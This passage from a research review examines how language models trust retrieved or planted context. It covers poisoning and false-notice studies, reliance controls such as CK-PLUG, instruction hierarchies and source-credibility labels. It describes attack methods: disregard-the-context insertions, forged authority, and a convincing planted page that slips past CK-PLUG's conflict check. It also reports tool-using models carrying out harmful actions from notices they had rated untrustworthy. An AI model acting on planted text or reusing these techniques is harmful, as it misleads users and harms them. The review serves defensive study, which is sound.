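In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that use tools to act on messages, for example by making a payment or changing a calendar entry. They showed each model false notices, asked it to rate each notice's credibility, and then asked it to act on the notice. Depending on the model, 27% to 99% of the notices it had rated untrustworthy still led to the harmful action. Teaching a model to recognise a false claim may therefore not be enough to stop it from acting on that claim.

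The researchers trained two models to refuse the requests in 249 false notices and carry out those in 249 genuine counterparts. They trained control versions for the same length of time on genuine requests only. They then tested all versions on 204 real attacks, adapted from fact-checked claims and fraudulent text messages. The table shows how often the models took the harmful action.

| Model and test | No further training | Genuine requests only | False and genuine notices |
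|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, credibility rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, credibility rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% |

Training on the genuine requests alone made both models more likely to carry out harmful requests, even though the genuine requests contained no misinformation. In every example, the model did what it was told, so nothing in the training encouraged checking. A developer who removed all false material from a training set could therefore make a model more compliant without intending to.

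Including the false notices reduced harmful actions considerably. But when Gemma rated credibility first, it correctly completed 83.9% of genuine requests, down from 97.5% before training. Llama's rate hardly changed, falling from 97.5% to 96.6%.

Much of the protection disappeared when the researchers left out the rating step. For Llama, the three training runs then varied so much that the 95% interval for the difference from the control version ranged from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. Asking about credibility was itself a defence, but an assistant reading ordinary messages would not usually be asked.

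These experiments measured actions that the user had explicitly requested. Repeating a false claim in an answer is a different failure, so the percentages do not apply to knowledge poisoning. The effect of the genuine-only training set is still a useful warning for RAG developers, who might fine-tune a model on a collection in which every document is trustworthy.

### Which training data teach discrimination

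Models seem to learn to tell reliable context from unreliable context when the training data include both and the preferred answer is always the true one. If every example rewards following the context, the model learns to trust whatever context it is given. Context-DPO, which rewards answers that follow false passages, is one example. In Kanaan and colleagues' work, training only on genuine requests had a similar effect on models' actions.

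Training only on misleading context can cause the opposite problem. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a benchmark that presents each of 1,000 questions under four conditions: no added context, a misleading hint, a correct hint and an irrelevant hint. The hints imitate material such as search snippets, lecture notes and answer keys. The paper compares DPO trained on misleading hints alone with SCOPE, a version of DPO that trains equally on all four conditions. Both methods train the model to prefer a correct response to a wrong one. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B.

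| Version | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO, misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

After training with only misleading hints, the model was less accurate when given a correct hint than when given none. If it had ignored the hints, its accuracy would have stayed at about 71%, so it had apparently learned to avoid the answer that a hint suggested. A test using only misleading hints would not have revealed this, because the two trained versions scored almost the same on them.

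Misleading-only training lowers accuracy with correct hints by different amounts in different models. Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 95.4%. Training with SCOPE had a modest advantage over prompting. On both models, a warning in the prompt achieved most of the improvement that SCOPE did on misleading hints, although SCOPE better preserved accuracy in the other conditions.

Training a model to abstain involves a similar trade-off. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, paired each question with one passage that was sufficient to answer it and one that was not. Training on more examples with answers made models more likely to answer without support from the passage, while training on more examples of abstention made them refuse even when the passage was sufficient.

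When the two kinds of example came from different datasets, models learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking the passage. The same could happen if all the false documents in a training set shared a writing style that the true ones lacked. Pairing true and false versions of the same material makes that shortcut harder to learn. Sun and colleagues found that their method was much less effective with unmatched pairs.

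Training a model to abstain when a passage lacks the answer would not protect it from a planted document, because the document supplies one. Zhang, Peng and colleagues can count a false passage as sufficient, and their benchmark includes questions built from counterfactual passages. A model could therefore abstain perfectly by their measure and still repeat whatever an attacker wrote.

Balanced training data cannot enable a model to check facts it has never learned. TRACE could train models to prefer memory over a wrong passage only on questions where their memory was right. For other questions, a model needs evidence from outside the text, such as the credibility labels that some researchers include in training.

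## Switches that set how far a model relies on context

Besides writing instructions and training models, researchers have built controls that let an operator adjust, for each question, how much a model relies on context. Controllable Context Sensitivity identifies a single number inside the model that the operator can set, while CK-PLUG reweights the candidate words just before the model chooses one.

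### Controllable Context Sensitivity

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) first trained models to obey an instruction about which source to use. Each example had a false context (such as a statement that Paris is in England), a question (such as where Paris is), and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely on it alone. The expected answer was France if the model was told to ignore the context and England if it was told to rely on it.

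The researchers gave credit only when a model answered correctly under both instructions:

pair accuracy = (1/|S|) Σ 1[a_ctx = context answer] × 1[a_mem = remembered answer]

S is the set of question-context pairs, a_ctx is the model's answer when told to use the context, and a_mem is its answer when told to ignore it. A model scores 0 if it always follows the context or never follows it.

After training on 2,048 examples, the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B scored between 85% and 95%. Llama reached about 88% without this training when the prompt included ten worked examples. It did much worse on arithmetic questions whose context redefined a number, for example by stating that 5 equals 9.

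The team then looked for the part of Llama that determines which source it answers from. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. The researchers ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied some activations from one run into the other. Copying those from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. The context's answer became likely only after layer 24, so the earlier layers apparently carried the choice of source rather than the answer itself.

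Finally, the researchers learned a single direction in the activations after layer 16 and replaced the model's value along it with one of their own:

h_new = h − (u · h)u + s·u

Here h is the vector of activations at the last position of the prompt, and u is the direction, scaled to length 1. Subtracting (u · h)u removes the model's own value along u, and s is the value that replaces it. The researchers set s to 6 to favor context and −6 to favor memory, and left the rest of h unchanged.

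A direction like this might correlate with the choice without affecting it. To test this, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set s by hand. The trained Llama model then had a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the prompt included the instruction and its activations were unaltered. The prompt was identical for both settings of s, so the change in s must have caused the change in the answers.

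The same direction worked in the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had not been trained on the task. With it, the model reached 73% pair accuracy, well above its score with written instructions. In the base model, which has had no chat training, the method scored 0% unless the prompt included examples. The team found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral.

The control worked best when the context stated the answer outright and the model could copy it. Most planted documents present a false answer in the same way.

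### CK-PLUG

CK-PLUG adjusts the model's predictions rather than its activations. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Parameters vs. Context: Fine-Grained Control of Knowledge Reliance in Language Models*. The TRACE paper has the same main title but is a separate work.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each one, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. CK-PLUG obtains two such predictions, p₀ from the question without the documents and p₁ from the question with them. It then compares how uncertain they are, using entropy:

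H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The confidence gain is H(p₀) − H(p₁). If it is negative, the documents have made the model less certain, and CK-PLUG treats the token as a point of conflict. Otherwise, it keeps the ordinary prediction p₁.

At a point of conflict, it gives each leading candidate a new score:

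score(x) = α log p₀(x) + (1 − α) log(p₁(x) / p₀(x))

The first term favours tokens that are likely given the model's training, and the second favours tokens that the documents made more likely. The operator chooses α between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the model rely more on its training. The software then converts the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the first animal to orbit the Earth, and its context includes a planted page about Albert II. The probabilities below are invented, and the example allows only three candidates.

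| Next token | No documents (p₀) | Planted page (p₁) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laika | 80% | 40% | 19% | 62% |
| Albert | 10% | 50% | 63% | 23% |
| Belka | 10% | 10% | 19% | 15% |

The entropy is 0.92 without the page and 1.36 with it, so the confidence gain is −0.44 and CK-PLUG intervenes. With α at 0.75, Laika's score is 0.75 × ln 0.8 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or −0.34. Albert's is 0.75 × ln 0.1 + 0.25 × ln 5, or −1.32, so Laika scores higher. With α at 0.25, Albert, the planted answer, leads by more than it did in the ordinary prediction.

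That last result follows from the formula, which can be rearranged to show that each new probability is proportional to p₀^(2α−1) × p₁^(1−α). At α = 0.5, the memory term disappears and the candidates keep the order they had with the documents. This is a simpler explanation for why Bi, Liu and colleagues found that this setting stayed close to the ordinary system, which they took as a sign of balance between memory and documents. Below 0.5, the control penalises tokens because the model remembered them, so a low setting leaves a system more exposed to poisoned documents than having no control.

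The researchers tested four open models on three datasets with false contexts. They counted how many answers contained the true answer, which they treated as the model's memory, and how many contained the false one. Their memory ratio is

MR = true answers / (true answers + false answers)

The table averages the published results over the three datasets.

| Model | MR, α = 0 | MR, no control | MR, α = 1 | False answers, no control | False answers, α = 1 |
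|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.9% | 40.0% | 70.3% | 48.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2% | 40.5% | 70.3% | 38.9% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 39.0% | 69.5% | 51.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7% | 28.7% | 56.4% | 49.8% | 28.9% |

The control has a wide range, but even at the setting most favourable to memory, between a fifth and just under a third of answers contained the false claim (last column). One likely reason is that CK-PLUG changes only tokens on which uncertainty rises, so the documents influence all the others as usual. Some of these answers may also have mentioned the false claim without endorsing it.

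It is unclear exactly when the control switches on. An appendix adds a stricter threshold for each model, but with the published formula and values, the control would switch on only if an entropy were negative, which is impossible. The experiments must have used a different formula or different values, so the worked example follows the simpler rule in the paper's main text.

### One setting for honest and planted documents

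Turning either control towards memory could stop the model from following the Albert II page, because its training data covered Laika. But neither control checks the page, so the model would answer from memory even when that memory is wrong. If its training data didn't cover a subject, the model would have no stored answer and might guess.

The setting also applies to all the retrieved documents together. Minder and colleagues' method changes one value at the end of the prompt, after the model has read everything. CK-PLUG compares the model's predictions without any documents to its predictions with the whole retrieved set. If the context contains nine honest pages and one planted page, neither method can discount only the planted page.

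How much a global setting costs depends on how much the honest documents help. Let c be the model's accuracy with honest documents, m its accuracy from memory and f its accuracy when a planted document is present. Relying on memory for every question gives more correct answers only if the share of poisoned questions exceeds

(c − m) / (c − f)

In the CK-PLUG experiments, Llama 2 7B answered 41.4% of Natural Questions items correctly with ordinary Wikipedia passages and 30.1% without any. Even if planted documents made every affected answer wrong, the model would do better from memory alone only when they reached more than 27% of questions. On T-REx, where the model fills in a missing fact about a person or thing, the figures were 42.3% and 11.8%, which raises the threshold to 72%. The threshold can be much lower for a more knowledgeable model. It is about 10% for GPT-4.1, based on Amirshahi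 and colleagues' general health results with their most damaging kind of text as the planted document.

An attacker who targets a few questions in a large system will not come near any of these thresholds. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and one false answer about a medicine may matter more than many false answers about film casts.

CK-PLUG should discard less useful information than ignoring the documents altogether. An accurate page that confirms the model's stored knowledge usually makes the model more confident, so CK-PLUG leaves that prediction alone. A page that corrects outdated knowledge may make the model less confident, just as a false page can. At a high α, CK-PLUG would then suppress the correction, so much of the useful information it discards would be new to the model.

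The best setting can also change within one conversation. Minder and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of an opinion article and then for criticisms of it. The summary should come from the article, but good criticisms draw on other knowledge. An operator could change the setting for each request, but it would still apply to every document in that request. Treating documents differently would require some basis for telling them apart, such as a weight for each source.

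Neither paper tested its control on documents written by an attacker, and no later study appears to have done so. Both used false contexts made for research. In one of the CK-PLUG datasets, a program had replaced the true answer with a random name or number of the same type, so one passage described a "Category 21" hurricane, although the highest category is 5. Success on such passages is weak evidence that the controls would work on a document written to persuade.

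Comparisons of poisoning defences do not fill this gap either. None of the methods that Zhang and colleagues benchmarked, and none of the main baselines in *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which tests a newer defence, has an adjustable control over reliance on context. The most similar method in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is AstuteRAG, which also draws on the model's own knowledge. On HotpotQA with a moderate number of extra correct texts, it cut the success of black-box PoisonedRAG from 20% to 5% and raised accuracy from 64% to 84%. Stored knowledge can therefore help against planted text, at least in GPT-4o-mini, but AstuteRAG also compares the passages with one another, which neither switch does.

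### When a document can move the switch

An operator who lowers a model's reliance on context needs that setting to hold. Whether it does depends on whether the control is in the prompt, which also contains the retrieved documents, or in software that text in those documents can't change.

The first form of Minder and colleagues' control is a line of text in the prompt, either a sentence or a numerical context weight, where 0 means use memory and 1 means use context. A retrieved document could contain a line that looks the same. The experiments did not test this, so it is unknown whether the trained models would distinguish a line in a document from the real control.

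Song and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary models face this risk. A one-sentence false claim changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer on 32% of their questions, and rephrasing it as a command to give that answer raised the rate only to 34%. Adding text that told the model to disregard the rest of the context raised the rate to 65%. The added text changed which text the model relied on without making any new claim about the subject.

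Setting the value in the activations blocks this route more firmly. The software overwrites the model's value along the chosen direction, erasing any change a document had made to it by layer 16. A document might still affect the answer in other ways, for example by arguing that the remembered fact is out of date. No one has tested whether such an argument still works under the intervention.

A document also can't change CK-PLUG's α when an operator sets it by hand, but it can affect the test that decides whether α applies. Suppose a more convincing page about Albert II changes the probabilities to 95% for Albert, 4% for Laika and 1% for Belka. The entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.32, so the confidence gain is positive. CK-PLUG then detects no conflict and leaves the planted answer at 95%, even with α set to 1.

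The attacker does not need to know about CK-PLUG for this to happen. Several attacks described earlier are already designed to make the false answer look settled, with invented institutional backing or an explanation of why the true answer is wrong. The evidence for the conflict test was also uneven, since false contexts raised uncertainty on average in all four models but had a weaker effect on two of them.

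Removing the test would close the gap, but the model would produce sensible text less often. To check for this, Bi, Liu and colleagues measured how often an answer contained either the true answer or the false one. With α at 1, applying the control to every token lowered this rate from 78.5% to 62.3% for Llama 2 and from 87.2% to 51.3% for Qwen2.5.

CK-PLUG also has an automatic mode, which sets α from the two entropies:

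α = H(p₁) / (H(p₀) + H(p₁))

For the first Albert II page, α is 0.60, which puts Laika back in first place with 47%, ahead of Albert with 35%. The control acts only when H(p₁) is the larger entropy, so α is then always above 0.5 and favours memory. But H(p₁) depends on the documents, so in this mode whoever writes the page has some influence over the setting. As a planted page becomes more convincing, α falls towards 0.5, and then the control stops acting.

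The automatic mode improved accuracy in most tests with ordinary Wikipedia passages. The largest gain was on a fact-checking task, where Llama 2's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.6%. None of those tests included an attacker. Minder and colleagues suggest a similar next step, in which the model decides for itself when to use the context, but it would make that decision after reading text that an attacker might have written.

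One of these designs needs access to a model's activations, and the other needs its full set of token probabilities. Companies that rent a model over the internet often get neither, so their switch is usually an instruction. Its security depends on whether the model follows instructions from the right source.

### Authority to instruct and reason to believe

Developers deal with that problem through an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of who may tell the model what to do. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, reorganised around five values, on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the ranking, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, is now in the section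 on faithfulness to human intent.

The previous version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions in detail. Fixed rules in the Spec come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and other untrusted material come last and have "No Authority". Retrieved documents normally reach the model in one of these forms, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless someone higher in the ranking has delegated authority to the text, as a user does by asking the model to follow the steps on a web page.

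*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so retrieved text presumably still has no authority. The new version makes manipulation by third parties a separate category of risk, whereas the old one listed it as an example of how a model might come to pursue the wrong goal.

If a model behaved this way, instructions in a document could not change the reliance setting. A developer's instruction to check sources would take priority over an instruction in a web page to trust that page. But the Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully match it.

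The hierarchy ranks instructions, so it doesn't cover false claims. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes the first version of the Spec, from 2024, in which OpenAI told models to treat instructions in untrusted text "as information rather than instructions". A model that follows this rule won't obey a command planted in a document, but the rule doesn't affect a page stating that Albert II was the first animal in orbit, because that claim is already information. The model still has to decide whether to believe the page. Denying the page authority doesn't settle that, because a page that correctly names Laika has no authority either.

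A document can also make itself more credible without giving any instructions. The planted document in CorruptRAG, for example, describes the true answer as outdated. Like turning up the switch, this makes the model rely more on the planted document. But because the claim is a statement of fact and not an instruction, a model could follow the chain of command perfectly and still accept it.

Sometimes the hierarchy helps the attacker. A developer has the authority to tell a model to answer only from the retrieved documents. A model that follows this instruction will repeat an answer planted in those documents, even if the attacker has included no commands.

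## Trusting documents by their source

The controls in the previous section apply a single setting to every retrieved document. Another approach gives each document its own weight, so that a page from a drug regulator influences the answer more than an anonymous forum post. For this to work, someone has to estimate how reliable each source is, and the model has to adjust its answer accordingly.

### How much a source should change an answer

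Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks the right one with probability r. When it picks a wrong one, it is equally likely to pick any of the three. The chance that it names option X is therefore r if X is right and (1 − r)/3 if another option is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds of X by the ratio of these two chances:

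new odds = old odds × 3r / (1 − r)

The odds of an answer X are the probability that X is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. An answer with a probability of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The table shows how the odds of such an answer should change when sources of different quality name it.

| Source's accuracy | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
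| 5% | 0.16 | 4% |
| 25% | 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 3 | 43% |
| 75% | 9 | 69% |
| 90% | 27 | 87% |

A source with 25% accuracy does no better than guessing, so its answer should not change the odds. If its accuracy is lower, its answer is evidence against that answer being correct. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, so that they can add instead of multiplying. A source with 90% accuracy should add 3.3 to the log-odds of its answer, and one with 25% accuracy should add 0.

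### Hints from a professor, a dog and a malicious actor

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared this standard with the behaviour of three small reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families. They added one sentence to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thinks the answer is C. They ran 800 questions hundreds of times each, with and without this hint, and measured how often the model gave the named answer, which could be right or wrong.

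On average, a hint added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds of the answer it named, whether the model had given that answer 10% or 90% of the time without the hint. The probabilities of the other options stayed in roughly the same proportions to one another. Bayes' rule also predicts this pattern, but it says the size of the shift should depend on the source's accuracy. The professor's opinion added 3.86 to the log-odds for Qwen and 3.42 for Gemma, while the dog's added 2.40 and 2.08.

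A shift of 2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The odds of an answer with a 20% probability then rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, which is a probability of 65%. That would be a reasonable response to a source that was right 71% of the time, but a dog is unlikely to be that accurate.

In another test, the prompt described an independent predictor and stated its accuracy. The table compares the average shifts in log-odds with the Bayesian standard.

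| Stated accuracy | Bayesian standard | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

Qwen's response was about right for a source with a stated accuracy of 95%, but much too strong for a poor source. Gemma's response hardly changed with the stated accuracy, so it gave poor sources too much weight and the best ones too little. Both models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the predictor was described as never right. They could move away from an answer when the hint ruled it out directly. When the hint said that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

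Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about 0.44 in both models, which is enough to raise a probability of 20% to 28%. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the hint as an instruction.

The test most like retrieval put the professor's or dog's opinion in a mock excerpt from an external question-and-answer page. One version added a sentence before the excerpt, warning that it was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. These are the average shifts in log-odds:

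| Model and source | Plain hint | In an excerpt | In an excerpt, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, professor | 3.68 | 3.67 | 1.71 |
| Qwen, dog | 2.23 | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, professor | 3.03 | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Gemma, dog | 1.91 | 3.18 | 1.63 |

The warning removed about half of each shift, whereas fully obeying it would have reduced the shift to 0. At Qwen's average shifts, the professor's opinion would raise an answer from 20% to 91% without the warning and to 58% with it. The dog's opinion swayed Gemma more when it appeared in an excerpt, as if being in a document gave it some authority.

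Guo and colleagues suggest that training could cause this kind of deference. They trained a tiny model on an artificial task and gave it the same reward for following an informative source and a useless one. It learned to follow the useless source too, although less strongly. The experiment shows that such rewards can cause deference, but not that they caused it in Qwen or Gemma.

All three models had two to four billion parameters, and most of the hints were single sentences with no supporting argument. Larger models may be better at discounting poor sources, but a real planted document would usually give more reasons to believe its claim.

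### Stated reliability in larger models

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four larger models with extended reasoning turned off where possible. The prompt included a claim that a source with a certain accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often each model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without the claim.

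| Model | 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching was sometimes reasonable given the information the model had. Questions in this benchmark can have up to ten options. With ten, the Bayesian multiplier is 9r/(1 − r), so a 90% source should multiply the odds of its answer by 81, enough to overturn all but a very confident answer. GPT-5.4 may have been that confident, or it may have given good sources too little weight. Qwen's flat response is harder to defend, because a model that took the numbers into account would follow a 90% source more often than a 20% one.

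The lowest rates could be noise. Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often a model switched to the same wrong option after reading an irrelevant sentence.

Models can also use a source's track record. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10. Every model picked the better forecaster to consult in at least 96% of trials. Five of the six also gave more credit to that villager's explanations of local events when they involved natural causes, but hardly any more when they involved spirits.

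The models' trust in a source therefore depended on the subject. Some dependence is sensible, because a newspaper can be reliable about elections and unreliable about drug interactions. A system that stores one reliability score per website cannot make that distinction.

### Knowing that a source is poor and acting on it

A model may rely on a poor source because it lacks information about the source's reliability, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. A reliability label can supply the missing information, but it helps less when the model already has the information and fails to use it.

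*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduced Learn2Discern, a benchmark built on 132 real news outlets with published reliability scores. The researchers asked 13 models for a number, such as the share of Americans who held some opinion in 1973, then told each model that a named outlet had given a particular figure and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three.

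A discerning model would change its answer more for a reliable outlet than for an unreliable one. All 13 models tested did little better than chance at this. An outlet's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, although neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures closer to the truth than their own answers, but no better at favouring reliable outlets.

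The model may have had some of the necessary knowledge but not used it. Simple instructions, such as asking it to rate the source's reliability before answering again, improved its discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which language models matched human ratings of sources moderately well.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found clearer evidence that models fail to use what they know about sources. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of various sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and gave each one a matching web address. All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately, and the prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy documents.

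The table shows how often each model made errors because of fan fiction in three tasks. In one, the fan fiction was the only document with an answer. In another, it contradicted *Britannica*. In the third, the model summarized two documents that each contained a different fact.

| Model | Only fan fiction has an answer | Fan fiction contradicts *Britannica* | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
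| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When *Britannica* and the story disagreed, OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose *Britannica*, so it could distinguish the sources and act on the difference. Yet when only the story had an answer, o3 almost always repeated it instead of abstaining. This resembles a data void, where no legitimate page competes with the planted one. Summaries were similarly difficult because the model could include the story's fact without rejecting anything in *Britannica*.

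In one summary task, Gemini's reasoning contained the statement that fan fiction was not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, also put conflicting sources side by side. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, organisation or event, so stored knowledge could not settle the question. The sources were invented too. Their measure was the change in an answer's probability when the prompt named the sources:

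source preference = Pr(A | tables with sources) − Pr(A | tables alone)

In the overall ranking, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. An attacker can buy circulation or followers more easily than a record of accuracy.

When asked directly which source was more credible, the models usually expressed the same preference as in their answers, but more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, they stated the opposite preference, so an operator can't rely on a model's description of which sources it trusts.

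These preferences look much firmer than those in Learn2Discern, where results were near chance. One reason may be that Schuster and colleagues compared broad types of source, while Ashkinaze and colleagues tested individual news outlets. They also gave their models only one source at a time, so the models could not compare sources.

### Training a model to use credibility labels

An operator can make the judgement outside the model and attach the result to each document. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, call their version of this credibility-aware generation. The model reads a label of high, medium or low credibility with each document. In their benchmark, the label combines relevance, age and source:

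credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T/t⌋, 1), S)

R is the document's relevance to the question and S is the reliability of its source, both on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). T is the document's age when the user asks the question, and t is how long news on that subject stays current. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down, so a document's relevance drops one level for each full period t, but never below 1.

Attackers write planted documents to look relevant and recent, but taking the lower of the two scores prevents either quality from raising a document's score above the reliability of its source.

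Existing models made limited use of these labels, so Pan and colleagues trained models to follow them. They took questions with known answers and labelled the documents for each one by relevance. They then gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer and had it write an explanation of that answer that took the labels into account. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on these explanations. The training labels did not reflect source reliability, so the models had to apply what they had learned to a new kind of label.

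The misinformation test used 480 news quiz questions with four options each. Articles from reputable news sites supported the right option, and fake articles written by language models supported a wrong one. The researchers gave all the fake articles the lowest source rating. The table shows accuracy as the share of fake articles increased.

| Model | 50% fake | 67% fake | 75% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
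| ChatGPT, no labels | 34.0% | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| ChatGPT, labels in prompt | 60.4% | 58.8% | 40.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no labels | 39.2% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, labels in prompt | 51.5% | 40.2% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on labels | 67.9% | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, labels in prompt | 32.5% | 31.0% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on labels | 52.9% | 52.9% | 48.3% |

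Labels alone helped ChatGPT (here a 2023 version of GPT-3.5) a great deal, but much of the benefit disappeared when three quarters of the articles were fake. The trained Mistral model lost only about 7 points as the share of fake articles rose from its lowest to its highest level, compared with 20 for the instruction-tuned Mistral with labels in its prompt. Training seems to have made the model more likely to follow the labels when most of the articles were fake.

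The trained model's best score was only 68%, which seems low for a test in which every fake article had a low label. A simpler defence, discarding every document with a low label, did worse. With this filter, ChatGPT scored 29.1% when three quarters of the articles were fake, little better than guessing. The labels also depended on relevance, so the filter may have removed some genuine articles. Because the scoring required the exact wording of the answer, the absolute figures are a poor guide to how much misinformation reached the answers.

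The model's performance also depends on how accurate the labels are. On three sets of questions without planted misinformation, replacing the automatic relevance labels with perfect ones raised the trained Llama 2 7B model's accuracy by an average of 14.4 points.

### Forged and borrowed credibility

The researchers could give every fake article a low source rating because they had written the fakes themselves. An attacker would try to get a higher rating, which would help most against a model that relies on those ratings. In Ravikiran and Vohra's test, raising a source's stated accuracy from 20% to 90% made Gemma follow the source's wrong answer 57 percentage points more often, compared with only 2 points for GPT-5.4.

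An attacker can most easily fake a trusted source by claiming authority in the document itself. Ravikiran and Vohra told the four models that "a subject expert" had chosen a wrong option, without naming the expert or giving any evidence. The models switched to that option on 41.1% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, compared with 12.5% when the prompt attributed the same choice to most people. Gemma followed the supposed expert 66.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 17.0%. AuthChain, the single-document attack described earlier, uses invented institutional backing to exploit the same tendency.

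An operator can avoid this weakness by identifying the source from something the document's author does not control, such as the address a crawler visited or the account that uploaded a file. The label also has to reach the model in a form a document cannot imitate. In credibility-aware generation, the label is ordinary text in front of the document, so a planted document could include a similar line, an attack Pan and colleagues did not test.

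If an operator cannot fully verify that documents come from their named source, those documents should get less weight than the source's reputation suggests. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time, but a share g of the documents under its name are forgeries that are always wrong. Documents under that name are then right 0.9 × (1 − g) of the time. If 10% are forgeries, accuracy falls to 81% and the multiplier for a four-option question drops from 27 to about 13. If half are forgeries, the multiplier is only about 2.5.

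Even that adjustment can be too small, because attackers concentrate their forgeries on particular questions. A source could have almost no forgeries overall, while most of the documents under its name on one targeted question are fake.

A planted document can also have a genuine address. The airline scammers put their pages on compromised government and university sites, so a check of the address would give those pages their hosts' good reputation. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models that process both images and text associate news brands with different levels of credibility, and warns that someone could exploit these associations to pass off unreliable content as credible.

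Sites with user-written pages are a particular problem because one address covers thousands of authors. In the SMeL Test, the models trusted Reddit more than the other unreliable sources. When o3 wrote summaries from a Reddit page and a more reliable document, 61% to 87% of the summaries used information from the Reddit page, depending on the other source.

Operators could reduce the problem by labelling parts of a site separately, for example by giving staff articles more weight than reader comments. This would not help if an attacker took over a staff account. None of the experiments with stated reliability or labels tested false text on a trusted site, so it is unclear how much finer labels would help.

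### Repetition by weak sources

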